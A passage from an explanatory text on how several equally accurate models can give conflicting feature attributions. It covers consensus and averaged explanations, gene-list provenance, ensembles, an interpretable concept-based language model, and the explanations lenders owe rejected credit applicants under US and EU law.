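A third option is to map the importance of several features together, as Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin did in *Exploring the cloud of variable importance for the set of all good models* (2020). Each good model becomes a point with one coordinate per feature. In the example, A is at (9,1), C at (3,3) and B at (1,9), with the other mixtures on a curve between them. There is no point at (1,1), so no good model ignores both features. The map can also reveal groups of models, but it becomes hard to read with many features.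 Showing every pair of twenty features would take 190 plots. Donnelly and colleagues also object that a slight change in the data could produce a very different map.

Gabriel Laberge and colleagues took a more cautious approach in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2023), keeping only the statements about importance that hold for every good model. Suppose the outcome also depends on an independent third feature, $x_3$, that scores 3 in A, B and C. The attributions are then (2,0,3), (0,2,3) and (1,1,3). The analyst would report that $x_3$ ranks above $x_1$ and $x_2$, and leave those two unranked relative to each other.

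This avoids overclaiming, but readers do not learn what the rival explanations are. A single unusual model can also remove a statement that all the others support. For example, if the class allows negative weights, $4x_1-2x_2+3x_3$ fits equally well but ranks $x_1$ above $x_3$. Even a statement that all the models support can be false. All 100 copies of BERT learned the same wrong rule about passive sentences.

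Even a weaker form of consensus can discard many features. Bensmail pooled 10,000 models from each of three classes and kept the genes that ranked in the top 50 in at least 70% of the pooled models. Only 19 genes remained. They included six of the 16 genes specific to strongly penalised linear models and neither of the two specific to weakly penalised ones.

The map is the best of these summaries for basins because it keeps the groups separate. If there are too many features to plot, an analyst can report the attribution of one representative model from each basin, and then the statements that all the good models agree on.

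### Why an average may match no model

Researchers who study gene activity often average the attributions of many models and publish the highest-scoring genes. Each gene on such a list may be important in some model even though no single model uses all of them. In this example, two models score four genes.

| Gene | First model | Second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| G2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
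| G3 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| G4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The top two genes are G1 and G2 in the first model and G3 and G4 in the second. Averaging the attributions puts G1 and G3 on top, a pair that neither model uses together.

Bensmail measures this problem with panel provenance, the largest share of a published list that appears in the top list of any one fitted model. With $P$ for the published list and $T_i$ for the top list of model $i$, it is

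$$\text{prov}(P)=\max_i\frac{|P\cap T_i|}{|P|}$$

In the table, it is one half. In Bensmail's tumour classifiers, explanations changed with the strength of the penalty. The averaged list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest model under LIME, and 42 under SHAP. That model's penalty was typically more than ten times as strong as the penalty at the centre of the range the simulated analysts searched, so the list mostly described a model they had not chosen.

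Averaging also produced new combinations of genes. For 43 of 50 simulated analysts, the averaged list covered the genes typical of strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any model they had fitted. These analysts would publish an explanation that none of the models whose accuracy they had measured actually had.

The second case was worse. Bensmail rebuilt a published workflow that uses gene activity to predict whether a tumour will resist radiation, and refitted it on 20 resamples of 915 tumour samples. The top 50 genes in the closest refit included only 23 of the 50 on the averaged list, and no gene on that list was in the top 50 of every refit.

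Differences between patients did not explain this. The top lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.887 when Bensmail explained one model on two separate groups of 40 patients, but only 0.108 when she explained two models on the same 40 patients.

For the tumour classifiers, an analyst could publish the closest model's own list, state its penalty, and add the list from the other end of the range. For the radiation workflow, she should report that retraining did not produce a stable list.

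A list can have high provenance and still be incomplete. When Bensmail kept only genes that were in the top 50 of at least 70% of an analyst's models, the LIME list shrank to 24 genes, and one model contained them all. But the list had lost all 11 genes found only in the most strongly penalised models. An analyst should therefore report a list's provenance, its length and the genes it leaves out.

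She should also report the range of settings she searched, because it can affect which experiments are done next. Bensmail simulated researchers who set aside the genes common to all the models, then each chose ten others for further study. Two search ranges that gave nearly the same accuracy led to shortlists that shared only 2.4 of their ten genes on average.

### Averaging the models instead

An analyst can make averaged attributions describe a real model by also averaging the models' outputs, which gives a combined model called an ensemble. The SHAP scores for a sum of functions are the sum of each function's scores, so with a fixed baseline, the ensemble's scores are the average of its members' scores. This works only if she uses the ensemble for predictions. The workflow that Bensmail simulated never builds an ensemble, and it rescales each attribution before averaging, so the result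 would not describe the ensemble exactly.

Ley, Tang and colleagues tested whether ensembles also make explanations more stable (*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, 2023). For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then formed 50 ensembles of a given size that shared no networks, and checked how often two ensembles gave the same top five features with the same signs.

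On one credit dataset, the median chance that a person's top features stayed the same rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of up to 20. On another, it rose from zero to about 40% with 12 networks. A more elaborate method reached the same level with two trained networks by adding slightly altered copies of networks along a low-error path between those two. On a third dataset, with 70 features, ensembles of four gave the same top SHAP features only 27% of the time, versus 11% for single networks.

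Ley and colleagues left out common training penalties that might have made the networks more alike, so explanations may vary less between networks in practice. They also used one set of hyperparameters per dataset. Ensembles trained with a different penalty might converge on a different explanation, as Bensmail's averages did.

Some of this stability is inevitable because averages vary less as the number of models grows. Suppose a pipeline returns A or B with equal probability. An ensemble of 100 models would give $x_1$ a weight of about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Large ensembles would therefore agree on an explanation close to C. That explanation would correctly describe the ensemble but not the real mechanism, because the outcome depends on $x_1$ alone.

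Stability can increase as the models get worse. When Ley and colleagues added random noise to the networks' weights and averaged the results, explanations sometimes kept getting more similar after accuracy started to fall. In the extreme case, models that ignore their inputs would all have the same explanation.

### Removing the freedom during training

A developer can constrain training so that fewer explanations are possible, instead of reporting several. She might penalize squared weights or remove correlated features. In the running example, removing $x_2$ leaves only A.

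*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes a version of this for language models. Its developers at Guide Labs built a library of over 33,000 concepts, such as topics and writing styles, and trained a model called Steerling-8B to use them in its predictions. The score for each possible output word $y$ is a sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that no concept explains. An analyst can read the contributions directly from the calculation instead of estimating them afterwards. During training, the developers also replaced random words with a mask symbol, so masking a word to test its importance does not create an unfamiliar kind of input, as deletion tests often do.

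Training runs that share these concepts can still differ in what they learn. The developers acknowledge that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. If one run learned this mixture and another did not, their explanations would use the same label for different things. The model also has concepts with no predefined label or meaning. After the main phase of training, up to 128 of the 160 concepts that could contribute to one output were of this kind.

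In the developers' own scaling experiments, the constraint seemed to reduce performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with the size of the training run. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six other models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. All six had used at least twice as much computing power, so the comparison cannot show how much of any gap comes from the constraint.

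In scientific discovery, the more serious objection is that a constraint may decide the answer in advance. Bensmail points out that removing one of two correlated genes determines which of them enters the literature, and that keeping only genes with a known function favours mechanisms biologists already understand. Similarly, if the model uses a cause that is missing from the concept library, that cause's contribution would end up in the remainder, in an unlabelled concept or under the wrong label.

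A constraint is easier to defend when it rests on evidence from outside the training data. If doctors record $x_2$ only after the outcome has occurred, then $x_2$ cannot cause the outcome, and an analyst looking for causes can remove $x_2$. If she removes $x_2$ only to get a single explanation, she has chosen A without evidence. In that case, she should report the constraint and show what happens when she removes $x_1$ instead.

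### Explanations owed to individuals

A rejected applicant is asking how the bank's model produced her rejection, so the bank owes her an explanation of that model, even if explanations of other models would differ.

Suppose the bank uses model A, accepts applicants with a score of at least 1, and rejects a woman whose two features are both 0. The reason is her low $x_1$. If the bank averaged the explanations of A and B, it would tell her that both features counted equally. She might then spend a year raising $x_2$ to 1 and still score 0. If the bank had used an ensemble of A and B, the two features would have counted equally, and the averaged explanation would be correct.

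US credit law takes a similar approach. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an application must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, so a factor that matters only in another equally accurate model would not qualify.

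Even when we know which model the bank used, we still have to choose a baseline. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts at least two baselines, the average points of applicants who only just passed and the average points of all applicants. The lender can report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the chosen average. In this invented example, the two comparisons give different main reasons for the same decision.

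| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 32 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is 8 points short on savings and 10 on payment history, so payment history comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points short on savings and 12 on payment history, so savings comes first. A lender should choose the comparison before seeing individual cases and tell applicants which one it used.

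Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including many assessments of creditworthiness. It applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, so the explanation should describe that system and not a collection of alternatives.

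As adopted in 2024, the Act made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article should check its date in the amended text.

Other models matter more when an applicant asks what to do next. If the bank retrains its model before she applies again, the new model may rely on $x_2$ instead, and advice based on A would no longer help her. The bank can still give A's reason for the past decision, but it should not promise that improving $x_1$ will help unless it commits to keeping A or has checked that the new model responds to $x_1$ in the same way.

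They also matter if she wants to challenge the bank's choice of model. Model A gives an applicant with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ a score of 0, while model B gives her a score of 2 and would accept her. Her low $x_1$ still correctly explains the rejection. But if A and B were equally accurate on past data, she can reasonably ask why the bank chose the model that rejected her, and the bank can answer only if it recorded its reasons.
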